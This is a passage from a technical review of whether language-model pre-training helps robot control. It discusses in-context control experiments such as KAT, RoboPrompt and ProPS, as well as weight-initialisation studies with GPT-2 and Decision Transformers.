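$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid \hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \ldots, \hat R_t, s_t), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the reward still wanted from step $t$ onwards. Both methods label good and bad trajectories with their outcomes, then give the model a good outcome as its target. A Decision Transformer learns how actions relate to outcomes by adjusting its weights on many trajectories from the task, while the language model must infer this from the few that fit in its prompt. Mirchandani and colleagues limited the prompt to 1,024 tokens. If every number and comma takes one token, a 20-move episode takes about 100 tokens, so only about ten episodes fit.

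The procedure is also a simple policy search that proposes a trajectory, tests it, keeps the best results and proposes again. On the grid, the search was essential because none of the models could immediately write a better trajectory from the random ones. text-davinci-003 consistently found a solution within 50 episodes, while smaller models sometimes kept repeating mediocre trajectories. The researchers averaged the results over five trials and compared them only with random exploration.

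### Balancing a pole

CartPole is a standard control exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The controller usually receives the position and velocity of both the cart and the pole. Mirchandani and colleagues gave the model only the pole's angle and velocity, each written as an integer from 0 to 100. The model chose the direction of each push and earned one point for every step the pole stayed upright, to a maximum of 200.

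The first 100 episodes used random pushes. The language models then controlled the cart for another 100 episodes, and several kept the pole up longer as the episodes went on. text-davinci-003 found a back-and-forth pattern of pushes that stabilised the pole. The control was closed-loop because the model received the new angle and velocity before every push.

It is also a very easy control problem. A short rule that pushes the cart towards the side where the pole is falling can work well, and the paper doesn't compare the language models with such a rule or with a standard learning algorithm. The prompt was also small, at 1,024 tokens. By the earlier token estimate, one perfect 200-step episode would nearly fill it, so the model could learn from fewer episodes as they improved.

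In early tests, the researchers called the two actions 0 and 1, and the models tended to choose 0. This bias was probably unrelated to the pole and came from language pre-training, since 0 appears often in ordinary text. Calling the actions 1 and 2 seemed to fix the problem.

### Training with a clicker

The last task used a method from dog training. Every two seconds, the robot moved its end effector a short way, and a person clicked if they liked the movement. For each movement, the prompt listed the reward (1 for a click, 0 for none), the positions of the end effector and an object, and the movement itself. The prompt included equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded movements, with the rewarded ones last. After two 30-second episodes of random movements, the model chose the movements, and the person could guide the robot to push the object.

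The person supplied much of the intelligence by judging every movement. Repeating whichever recent movement earned a click might work nearly as well when the object only has to go in one direction. The paper presents the task as a demonstration and doesn't test that alternative.

### Extrapolation or search by trial?

The cup task shows some extrapolation without any trial and error. The grid and CartPole results are harder to interpret, because the procedure around the model can produce improvement by itself. For example, a program that ignored the requested reward and copied one of the best trajectories with a few random mistakes would still improve over enough episodes, without extrapolating. Most mistakes would make the trajectory worse, and the result would rank lower in the list or drop out of the prompt. Occasionally a mistake would help, and that trajectory would become the new best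 example.

A comparison with random exploration can't rule out simple copying, because random exploration never uses what earlier episodes revealed. The missing comparison is with a program that copies earlier episodes with random changes, run for the same number of episodes. Another useful test would keep the examples fixed and ask for a reward of 50 instead of 98. A model that had learned what the rewards meant should then score lower.

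There is some evidence that the language model contributed more than random mistakes. On the grid, every model used the same procedure, and text-davinci-003 did much better than the smaller ones, so its proposals must have been better in some way. It might just have been better at copying the useful parts of a trajectory. Overall, the language model seems to have been a reasonable proposal generator inside a search that also depended on testing and sorting.

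### What the paper claimed about language pre-training

Mirchandani and colleagues wrote that using language models for low-level control offered a glimpse of "how the patterns among words could be transferred to actions". They also said that the models' skills were certainly not enough to replace specialised algorithms, and that the method was too slow, expensive and unpredictable to use outside a controlled laboratory.

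In their discussion, they said the results had implications for "the role of language pre-training" in models that learn robot control end to end. The larger hypothesis comes from this remark, and it goes well beyond the experiments, in which nobody trained a robot policy end to end. A frozen model can be good at continuing trajectories in a prompt even if its weights are a poor starting point for learning from camera images and motor commands. The two studies they cite for the point instead fine-tuned language-model weights on other kinds of data.

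They also expected many of these abilities to keep improving as models moved from text to images and video. If a multimodal model did control a robot better, that alone wouldn't show whether it had become better at continuing abstract patterns or simply benefited from seeing the cup.

### Simulating the future in the prompt

Mirchandani and colleagues described their method as a simplification of one from *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2022). Policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates how much reward each action would lead to under the current policy, switches to the best action, and repeats.

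Brooks and colleagues had a frozen model make the estimates by imagining what would happen. For every available action, the model predicted the reward, the next state and whether the episode would end, using examples of past transitions in the prompt. It then chose the next imagined action in the style of recent trajectories, and continued until the imagined episode ended. The value of the first action $a$ was

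$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{u}\gamma^{k-1}r^{(k)}$$

where $r^{(k)}$ is the predicted reward at step $k$, $u$ is the last step and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

One task was a row of eight cells, with a reward of 1 for choosing "try goal" in cell 4. Suppose the agent is in cell 2 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.8. If the model simulates two moves right and then "try goal", moving right has a value of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Choosing "try goal" in cell 2 has a value of 0, so the agent moves right. Later prompts then include the agent's real experience, which should improve the model's next predictions.

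The language-model method was the only one that learned a good policy on all six toy problems, each of which was run four times. Standard tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for every state and action it has tried, failed on at least one. So did a program that searched past experience for the same state and action and copied whatever had happened next. The 2023 paper lacked a copying baseline of this kind, and the comparison suggests that the language model could generalise to situations it hadn't met. The baseline needed an exact match, though, so a program that used similar states might have done better.

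The method is also a less pure test of pattern continuation, because the prompts represented states and actions as Python code with meaningful names and included hints, such as whether the agent was in the goal cell. Without the hints, the method no longer did as well across all six problems. Only the largest version of Codex, a model trained on code, learned consistently.

### Prompting a robot to walk

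Walking is a much harder test of low-level control. In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 control a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. The model received the robot's recent history and output 12 target joint positions ten times per simulated second. An ordinary controller then moved the joints towards those targets, updating 200 times a second. GPT-4 was too slow to keep up, so the researchers paused the simulation until each answer arrived.

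The prompt began with a recording of a walking policy, which first had to be trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4's own commands gradually replaced that recording. The robot could walk on flat and uneven ground, and once recovered after nearly falling, but its gait was worse than that of many learned policies, which usually run at 50 Hz or more. GPT-4 was therefore extending a skill already learned through reinforcement learning. It didn't simply replay the recording, since its joint movements were noticeably different and more regular.

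Longer histories improved walking, up to the limit of 50 steps, or five seconds. A prompt containing only past actions, with no measurements of the robot's state, failed. Raw decimals also failed in a 20-second test with a reduced set of measurements, where converting the values to whole numbers raised the success rate from 0% to 60%. The conversion kept each value in one token, and spaces between digits had helped with the grid puzzles in the same way.

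But the history wasn't enough, because when the researchers removed the written description of the task, the joints and the meaning of the numbers, the robot almost never walked. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4 was only continuing a pattern. The description may have supplied knowledge of legs and walking, or it may have helped the model work out which number belonged to which joint. Each condition had only five trials of ten seconds, and small changes to the prompt could greatly affect the result, so it's hard to say how much each part contributed.

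Wang and colleagues also tried text-davinci-003, the best model in most of the 2023 pattern experiments, and it couldn't make the robot walk.

### Letting the model choose a policy's numbers

A language model can set the numbers inside a small policy and let that policy run at full speed, instead of choosing every movement itself. For CartPole, a linear policy scores each of the two actions with a weighted sum of the four measurements plus a constant, then takes the action with the higher score. The policy has ten numbers, four weights and a constant for each action.

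Zhou, Grover and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Prompted Policy Search*, or ProPS. The model reads the earlier sets of numbers with their rewards, proposes a new set and receives its reward. This is close to the 2023 procedure, but each line holds a policy instead of a trajectory. The basic prompt presents the task only as maximising a mathematical function. A second version, ProPS+, describes the task in words.

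The researchers compared GPT-4o with seven standard reinforcement learning algorithms on 15 simulated tasks. Each method had ten trials per task and 8,000 episodes per trial. The table shows average best rewards for six of the tasks.

| Task | Best standard algorithm | ProPS | ProPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 465 | 478 | 500 |
| Swimmer | 53 | 219 | 227 |
| Hopper | 717 | 284 | 356 |
| Walker | 519 | 147 | 127 |
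| Nim (a game) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| FrozenLake | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The basic version beat all the standard algorithms on seven of the 15 tasks without knowing what the tasks were, which is decent evidence of a general skill at using numerical feedback. The rewards on one task also rose steadily as the prompt included more past attempts, so the model was doing more than adjusting its latest guess. Reinforcement learning did much better on Hopper and Walker, where a simulated body has to move on legs.

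Describing the task helped most with Nim, presumably because the model could use the game's rules. It hurt on FrozenLake, a grid of ice, because GPT-4o planned as though every step would go where intended, although the ice was described as slippery in the prompt. Knowledge from text can therefore improve a policy or mislead the search for one.

The seven algorithms in the comparison didn't include a simple random or evolutionary search over the same small set of numbers, an omission that matters for the pattern hypothesis. According to Irshayyid, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control*, the basic prompt also gave the model unusual help by including the best reward that any policy could achieve. Engineers working on a new robot wouldn't normally know that figure.

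Their own version removes this help and multiplies every policy parameter by a secret positive number before showing it to the model. The prompt lists the ten best attempts from worst to best, much like the 2023 prompts. This version beat ProPS on seven of ten tasks and standard algorithms on five of six, with policies of up to 782 parameters. The method evidently works without the parameters' true scale, although the prompt still describes the task. This version also splits the reward into parts, such as forward progress and effort, so its gain over ProPS doesn't come only from the model's skill at continuing patterns.

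### When the model's proposals make things worse

Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026) provide the best evidence on extrapolation and search in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*. They reran ProPS with a smaller open model and half as many episodes. ProPS then beat the best standard algorithm on only five of ten tasks, and its average best score on CartPole fell to 428, compared with 491 for reinforcement learning.

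The model then proposed a policy, examined a recording of what it did, and revised it. When every revision was accepted, 34% of revisions on CartPole and 32% on the game Pong lowered the reward. Testing each revision and keeping the better policy improved the average reward on all ten tasks. In one CartPole case, the model changed two weights slightly, from −0.5 to −0.3 and from −1.8 to −1.5, and explained that the changes targeted occasional failures. The explanation was sensible, but testing showed that the reward fell from 436 to 173.

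Trying two proposals drawn from the same reward history and keeping the better one wasn't enough either, and this method remained among the weakest. The full system, which gave the model a typical recording, summary statistics and advice to leave good policies alone, matched or beat every baseline's best result on all ten tasks. The model was most useful when it could diagnose what a policy had done, which is a different skill from continuing a column of numbers.

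### Writing the controller as code

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) moves even further from pattern continuation. Its method, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro a Python description of the states, actions and reward. The model writes complete policies as programs, receives the results of the best one after each round, and then writes new ones.

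PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments. In 11 of them, it needed less than a tenth as much interaction. The results for robots depended on the action interface. When actions were small displacements of a robot arm's end effector, PromptPO learned from less experience than reinforcement learning on all four tasks. When actions were joint torques (the turning forces at each joint), it did worse than reinforcement learning across the set of tasks.

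The model wrote proportional controllers for the robots and then tuned them. These controllers push harder the further the robot is from its target, and they are a standard design found in many textbooks and code examples. The model seems to have learned from text how engineers control things, which is different from skill with abstract sequences or knowledge of everyday objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for ProPS, since training data contain many descriptions of optimisation methods and logs of reinforcement learning runs.

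Some of the environments were probably in the training data too. The model reproduced one maze layout from public documentation, so the researchers replaced it. They also created five random grid worlds that the model couldn't have seen. PromptPO matched reinforcement learning on these by writing planning algorithms, although both methods failed on two of the five.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge that the comparison is deliberately unequal, because reinforcement learning starts with random weights while Gemini is already pre-trained. Gemini needed less interaction, which shows how useful pre-training can be, but not how much of the benefit came from language, because Gemini learned from images as well as text.

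## Can a text-only model imitate a task from a few demonstrations?

In most of the tasks so far, the model continued a motion or tried to raise a reward. Imitation is harder because the right motion depends on where the objects are. A text-only model can't see them, so another system must first turn the scene into numbers. Di Palo and Johns (2024) built such a system, called KAT, in *Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics*. With it, GPT-4 Turbo could imitate everyday tasks from ten demonstrations without further training.

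### How KAT turns a photograph into a prompt

1. A camera on the robot's wrist photographs the table from above and measures the depth of the scene. DINO, a vision model trained on web images, then produces a long list of numbers for each small patch of the photograph. Patches that show similar things, such as the handles of two different mugs, get similar lists.
2. A matching program finds ten patches that all the demonstration photographs have in common. In a new photograph, it looks for the closest match to each of the ten. The depth measurement gives each match a position in 3D space, and these ten positions are the keypoints.
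3. To give a demonstration, a person moves the arm through the task by hand while the system logs the pose (position and orientation) of the end effector four times a second. KAT writes each pose as the positions of three imaginary points fixed to the gripper. That takes nine numbers, and a tenth records whether the gripper is open or closed.
4. The prompt lists the keypoints and poses from every demonstration, then the keypoints from the new photograph. GPT-4 Turbo writes the poses that should follow.
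5. The three points of a real gripper always form the same triangle, but the model's three points might not. A program therefore finds the closest correct triangle and converts it back into a pose. The robot executes the whole list without taking another photograph, so this is open-loop control.

The prompt's instructions call the model a "pattern generator machine" and explain that the points are (x, y, z) coordinates. They don't mention a robot, an object or a task, so knowing what a mug is can't help GPT-4 Turbo. KAT is therefore a fairly clean test of the pattern prior.

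### KAT against trained policies

Di Palo and Johns tested KAT on a real arm with nine tasks, including wiping the edge of a plate, loading a toy espresso machine and standing a bottle upright. Each task had ten demonstrations and ten trials. Where the task allowed, half the trials used objects that weren't in the demonstrations. The comparison methods trained on the same demonstrations for about ten minutes per task.

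| Method | Input | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| KAT | keypoints | 68% |
| Diffusion Policy | keypoints | 59% |
| Small feed-forward network | keypoints | 50% |
| Diffusion Policy | images | 10% |

Switching from images to KAT's encoding raised Diffusion Policy's success rate by 49 percentage points. Replacing Diffusion Policy with a language model added only 9 more, or 8 trials out of 90, which could easily be due to chance. Half of the gain from the language model came from one task, pushing a T-shaped block into line, in which the demonstrations used two strategies and the robot had to commit to one.

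KAT's advantage also shrank with more data. Di Palo and Johns varied the number of demonstrations from 5 to 40 on four of the tasks. KAT led up to 20, but at 40 the keypoint version of Diffusion Policy overtook it on some tasks. *Robust Instant Policy* (Oh, Salcedo-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from tests of KAT with GPT-4o on ten tasks, half of them simulated. With ten demonstrations, KAT succeeded 54% of the time and the keypoint version of Diffusion Policy 52%. In simulation, trained policies overtook KAT at 20 demonstrations. A useful prior should show this pattern, because it matters most when data are scarce.

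Diffusion Policy reached 50% from images in the second study, compared with 10% in the first. The tasks and equipment differed, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on any single comparison with a trained baseline.

Oh and colleagues also examined how KAT fails. Most of the trajectories that GPT-4o wrote for one cube-pushing task were good, but one was far off, so they asked for five trajectories each time and combined them with a statistical method that gives outliers little weight. This raised the success rate from 54% to 80%, while a version that assumed Gaussian noise reached 64%. GPT-4o evidently found the pattern more often than its single answers suggest, but a robot that executes one bad trajectory can still fail.

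### RoboPrompt

*In-Context Learning Enables Robot Action Prediction in LLMs* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires the model to write much less. Its system, RoboPrompt, keeps only a demonstration's keyframes, the moments when the arm almost stops or the gripper opens or closes. This reduces more than 200 frames to between 5 and 15.

RoboPrompt also describes each object by its name and a single pose instead of keypoints. On the real robot, separate vision models find the object and estimate its pose. In simulation, the simulator supplies the object's exact centre, so no perception is needed. RoboPrompt converts positions to integers from 0 to 99 and divides angles into steps of 5°. Each example in the prompt consists of the objects, an instruction such as "close the laptop", and the keyframe poses. The prompt also tells the model that it is a robot with a gripper, so the model can use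 its knowledge of words as well as patterns.

With ten demonstrations per task, GPT-4 Turbo prompted using RoboPrompt averaged a 51.8% success rate on 16 simulated tasks. KAT and VoxPoser, a system in which a language model builds a map of where the gripper should go, each averaged about 21%. RoboPrompt averaged 86% on eight of the tasks, such as pressing a button and turning a tap, but only 17.5% on the other eight, such as screwing in a light bulb and sorting shapes. RVT-2, a policy trained on far more demonstrations, averaged about 93% on the first group and 82% on the second. Ten examples seem to be enough for motions that mostly require reaching the right place, but not for precise or multi-stage tasks.

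On six tasks with a real arm, RoboPrompt averaged 73%, compared with 48% for VoxPoser and 35% for KAT. Yin and colleagues also varied parts of the system:

- Keyframes raised success by nearly 20 points on average over poses sampled at regular intervals.
- Two demonstrations instead of ten still gave about 40% in simulation.
- Adding an observation at every keyframe gained only 0.7 points, probably because the objects stayed still.
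- Writing poses as KAT's point triplets brought no benefit.

On the 16 simulated tasks, GPT-4o scored 56.3%, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters 48.8%, and Llama 3 with 8 billion 28.3%. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o can also take images as input, so "text-only" describes these prompts better than it describes the models' training. Qwen2-7B is a text-only model, and it came within 3 points of GPT-4 Turbo. This kind of imitation evidently requires neither training on images nor a very large model.

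That result also weakens the case for Di Palo and Johns's prediction that robots would improve automatically as language models improved. They found that KAT worked better with each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 Turbo. However, ten of KAT's demonstrations contain more than 2,000 numbers, and GPT-2 could take only 1,024 tokens, so at least part of the improvement must have come from later models being able to take longer prompts.

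One of RoboPrompt's real-world tasks clearly depended on language. Every demonstration showed the robot pressing a single coloured button, while the test instructions named up to six buttons to press in order. RoboPrompt succeeded in 80% of trials. The demonstrations showed how to press a button, but the model had to get the colours and their order from the instructions.

### GPT-4 without demonstrations

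KAT gives the model demonstrations and no description of the task. Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, had tried the reverse, describing 30 everyday tasks to GPT-4 in words without demonstrations or ready-made motions. GPT-4 could query a vision system for the position and size of any object. It then planned the steps and wrote Python code that generated a dense sequence of gripper poses.

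GPT-4 completed most of the tasks on a real robot arm in at least one of five trials. In a simulated version with exact object positions, its success rate averaged 57.3%, compared with 22.0% for Code as Policies, an earlier system that relied on ready-made motions and worked examples.

The format of the answer made little difference for most tasks, but it mattered a great deal for drawing a circle or a five-pointed star. GPT-4 succeeded in 60% of those trials when it wrote code and in 10% when it wrote the positions directly as numbers. The code drew on GPT-4's knowledge of geometry, so a model can succeed at low-level control with little help from direct pattern continuation.

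Wrong gripper poses caused 48.3% of the failures, and planning mistakes caused 25.9%. GPT-4 often chose the right action but got the exact position wrong. When it had to pick up a bowl, for example, its first attempt always aimed for the centre, where there is nothing to grip. It once grasped the rim after two rounds of replanning, which raised success on that task from 0% to 20%. A demonstration would have shown from the start that the bowl should be gripped by the rim.

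### Two bowls and a third

Suppose a person demonstrates the grasp twice, and each coordinate is in centimetres:

| | Bowl centre | Grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 40 50 10 | 46 50 14 |
| Demonstration 2 | 60 30 10 | 66 30 14 |
| New bowl | 58 50 10 | ? |

In both demonstrations, the grasp is 6 cm further along x than the bowl's centre and 4 cm higher. Adding the same offset to the new position gives 64 50 14.

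Copying the grasp from the nearest demonstration gives 46 50 14, which misses by 18 cm. Two demonstrations are too few for linear regression to determine a unique rule, because a general linear rule for one coordinate of the grasp has four unknowns, a weight for each of the bowl's three coordinates and a constant. The usual solution is to choose the rule with the smallest weights, which fits both demonstrations perfectly but puts the new grasp at 55 41 14, almost 13 cm from the rim.

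The model has to select the rule that the gripper moves with the bowl over all the other rules that fit the demonstrations, even though the new bowl lies within their range on every axis and the problem looks like interpolation. A prior supplies this preference, but a programmer can also supply it without a language model by writing the offset rule in one line. Regression would also reach the right answer with a third demonstration in which the bowl is off the line between the first two, as long as the bowl stays on the table, so ten demonstrations of a single object are more than enough.

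### How much the encoding does

A mug is harder than a bowl because its handle can point in any direction. When the mug turns, the offset from its centre to the handle turns with it, so no fixed offset works. KAT's keypoints largely remove this difficulty. Take four keypoints $k_1, \ldots, k_4$ on a rigid object that don't all lie in one plane. Any point $p$ that keeps its place relative to the object is then

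$$p = w_1k_1 + w_2k_2 + w_3k_3 + w_4k_4, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 = 1$$

and the weights stay the same however someone moves or turns the object. At the moment of the grasp, each of KAT's three gripper points is a point of this kind. The correct answer is therefore a weighted sum of numbers already in the prompt, and rotation has become a linear problem.

Angles lack this property, which may be why GPT-4 Turbo did better with point triplets than with a position and angles in Di Palo and Johns's tests. Triplets didn't help RoboPrompt in simulation, possibly because the prompt contained only the centre of each object, so the model had no keypoints to combine.

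KAT's success with new objects also depends heavily on its vision model, DINO, which was trained on images. When the robot scoops chocolate powder from an unfamiliar cup, DINO has to find the parts that correspond to those of the demonstration cups. GPT-4 Turbo receives ten positions in a consistent order, but no images and no indication that the cup has changed. Replacing DINO with either of two other vision models lowered the success rate.

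Keypoints don't make the problem trivial, because real keypoints are noisy and ten of them give 30 input numbers, so ten demonstrations still leave a linear rule underdetermined. Linear regression and nearest-neighbour copying are therefore obvious controls, but Di Palo and Johns tested neither for KAT, and Yin and colleagues tested neither for RoboPrompt. The nearest substitute for these controls is the small feed-forward network that scored 50%, but training a network from random weights is a poor way to learn from ten examples.

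### Simple methods with the same numbers

*In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (Van der Merwe and Jha, 2025) included such controls for a related problem. A robot slid a puck, swung a rope or rolled a ball towards a target, then corrected its next attempt. GPT-4o received 20 examples of similar errors, each with the correction that would have fixed it, and wrote a new correction. The model had no step-by-step demonstration to imitate, but it still had to infer a numerical rule from examples.

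The table shows the average final distance from the target, in pixels for the real ball.

| Task | GPT-4o | Linear model fitted to nearby examples |
|---|---|---|
| Puck, unknown size and friction | 0.013 | 0.053 |
| Puck, changing target | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Rope, unknown lengths | 0.007 | 0.042 |
| Rope, changing target | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Real ball, changing target | 17 | 34 |

GPT-4o did better than a straight-line fit in four of the five comparisons. It also beat simple averaging of the nearest corrections on all four simulated tasks. On the rope with unknown lengths, however, trying random changes and keeping the best did just as well as GPT-4o.

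The closest experimental control for imitation itself is in *Bimanual Robot Manipulation via Multi-Agent In-Context Learning* (Palma, Spinelli and colleagues, 2026). Its system, BiCICLe, extends RoboPrompt to two arms. The language model plans the leading arm's whole path in one call. In a second call, it receives that path and the object positions, then plans the other arm's path. The prompts name the objects but don't describe the task.

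Palma and colleagues tested 13 simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each. They also fitted XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, to the same demonstrations.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| BiCICLe | 70.5% |
| RoboPrompt, separate prompt for each arm | 64.4% |
| RoboPrompt, one prompt for both arms | 60.6% |
| XGBoost | 49.1% |
| KAT, two versions | 17.4% and 20.3% |

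All the methods used GPT-5-mini except XGBoost, which uses decision trees. The decision trees did better than both versions of RoboPrompt at pushing a box, lifting a ball and sweeping, but much worse than BiCICLe at handing an object from one arm to the other (37% against 94%). Decision trees are a weak control here because they divide the demonstrations into groups and output roughly constant values for each group, so they can't simply add an offset to a new position. A linear method might have closed more of the gap.

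The comparison also depends on the language model. With Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter text model, BiCICLe averaged 55.6% and the single-prompt version of RoboPrompt averaged 51.9%, less than 3 points above the decision trees. GPT-5-mini had a larger advantage, but some of it may come from working out the rule explicitly, since the model can reason before it answers.

The encoding made an even bigger difference. With GPT-5-mini as the model in every case, success ranged from 17% with KAT's image keypoints to 70% with BiCICLe's object centres, which relied on perfect object outlines from the simulator. On a real two-armed robot, BiCICLe averaged 53.3% over three tasks. Other recent systems show demonstrations to GPT-6 Astra or train policies on robot data to learn in context. However, *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a finding that one demonstration gives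 no overall gain when a language model acts directly as the policy.

### Imitation without a language model

These results leave open whether language is a particularly good source of the prior. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar ability from TabICLv2, a model trained on neither language nor robot data. It learned to predict missing entries in numerical tables from the complete rows around them, and it handles each new table by in-context learning.

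Xu and colleagues turned a demonstration into a table with one row for each moment. Each row's inputs were the robot's position and compressed DINO features of the camera images, and its outputs were the next eight actions. To control the robot, they added its current observation as a new row with the actions missing. TabICLv2 predicted the missing actions, the robot executed them, and the process repeated with a new observation, making the control closed-loop.

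They then replaced TabICLv2 with simple methods and kept everything else the same. The table shows average success with one demonstration on held-out tasks from two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and Meta-World.

| Predictor | LIBERO | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 62.7% | 49.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1% | 14.1% |
| Linear model | 16.8% | 44.1% |
| Boosted decision trees | 2.2% | 16.1% |

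With five demonstrations, TabICLv2 reached 81.3% and 84.5%. Each simple method did badly on at least one benchmark, so pre-training gave TabICLv2 something that copying and straight lines couldn't. This supports the broad idea behind the 2023 proposal, that a frozen model trained on unrelated data can supply a useful pattern prior for robot control. It also weakens the argument for text in particular, because pre-training on tables of numbers was enough.

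Xu and colleagues didn't run the same test on a language model, so nobody yet knows which kind of pre-training gives the better prior. The comparison would be practical, because TabICLv2 did equally well on LIBERO with a smaller set of image features. At that size, one demonstration is 6,000 to 12,000 numbers, which would fit easily into a current language model's prompt.

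## Does a policy learn better when it starts from language-model weights?

A policy that starts from a language model's weights can be compared with one trained from scratch, which isn't possible with prompting. Early results seemed to strongly favor language pre-training. They look weaker now, partly because some of the from-scratch baselines were badly trained and partly because pre-training on random numbers has worked about as well as pre-training on Wikipedia.

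### A frozen language model on other tasks

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) adapted OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 to tasks that involve neither ordinary text nor robots. They froze its attention heads and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the vectors that mark each token's position, and the layer-norm parameters, which rescale the numbers inside each layer. For one image task, they trained about 107,000 of the model's 124 million parameters, or 0.086%.

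The trained parts can't move information between positions in a sequence, so the network had to use attention learned from text whenever a task required it to compare distant parts.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The third column is for a frozen network with ordinary random weights, and the fourth is for one whose random weights were drawn to match the mean and standard deviation of GPT-2's weights in each layer.

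| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Frozen random weights | Random weights with GPT-2's statistics | Fully trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a partly hidden string of bits | 100 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Comparing two strings of bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps (nested list arithmetic) | 38.4 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 68.2 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 70.3 |
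| CIFAR-10, one grey pixel at a time | 38.6 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 42 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 9 |

Frozen GPT-2 nearly matched the fully trained networks on most tasks and beat them on proteins. Lu and colleagues concluded that language models learn a kind of computation that works on any sequence.

The fourth column complicates this. On bit recall, list arithmetic and digits, copying only the statistics of GPT-2's weights recovered most or all of its advantage over ordinary random weights. Much of the benefit on those tasks seems to have come from weights of a suitable size. Copying the statistics didn't help with photographs, so GPT-2's weights did contain something useful beyond their statistics. Frozen weights from an image model scored 72.5% on the photographs, so text wasn't always the best source of pre-trained weights.

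### The effect of the learning rate

The comparison with fully trained networks was the weak point. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every task except proteins. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, running each setting three times. They also fixed two faults in the list-arithmetic data. The original code cut problems off at 512 tokens, although some had 2,000, and dropped the closing brackets.

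| Starting weights and training | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mostly frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text, mostly frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, all weights trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text, all weights trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

With a well-chosen learning rate for each method, training all the weights beat freezing on every task. The original learning rate was just below the point at which full training collapses, which made freezing look better than it was. On the pixel task, any lower rate would have reversed the original result.

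Text-trained weights still beat random weights on all four tasks when both were frozen, so one part of the claim survived. When the whole network was trained, starting from text-trained weights added nearly 6 points on the pixel task, very little on digits and nothing on the other two. Full training is closer to how researchers usually build a policy. Rothermel and colleagues left open why the benefit of text in that setting depended on the task.

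### Wikipedia and the Decision Transformer

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, moved the idea to control. They started with a Decision Transformer, which learns by minimising the squared difference between the recorded action $a_t$ and the predicted action $\hat a_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_t \lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when the trained policy runs, a program subtracts each reward from the target total reward before the next step. If the target is 3,000 and the first action earns 3, the network next receives 2,997 as its target.

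States and actions enter this network through new input layers, which bypass what a language model has learned about digits, so any benefit must come from the layers between input and output.

Reid and colleagues added two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\cos} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\cos} = -\sum_i \max_j \cos(I_i, E_j)$$

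Here $I_i$ is the vector for one input, such as a state, and the $E_j$ are vectors for words or clusters of words. The cosine term pulls each input towards the closest word vector. A set of joint angles then resembles the inputs from the network's text training, although the choice of word has no meaning. The last term continues the training on text. Both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, fall to zero within the first 5,000 steps. In a test on three datasets, removing either term lowered the scores by at most 1.2 points, so most of the gain didn't come from the added losses.

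The researchers tested two main language models. One had the same three-layer design as the original Decision Transformer and was trained on Wikipedia articles for six hours. The other was GPT-2, with 84 million parameters in this setup. The control tasks used recordings of three simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

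| Starting weights | Average over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Random (original Decision Transformer) | 74.7 |
| Wikipedia | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | 80.1 |
| Text half of CLIP, which matches captions to images | 76.3 |
| ImageGPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel | 3.7 |

Half of GPT-2's gain came from two of the three Hopper datasets. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the gain was only 0.2 points. Both language models also scored slightly higher than the Decision Transformer on four Atari games, but the results varied widely between the three runs. On Breakout, for example, the Wikipedia model scored 280 with a spread of 64, compared with 268 for the Decision Transformer.

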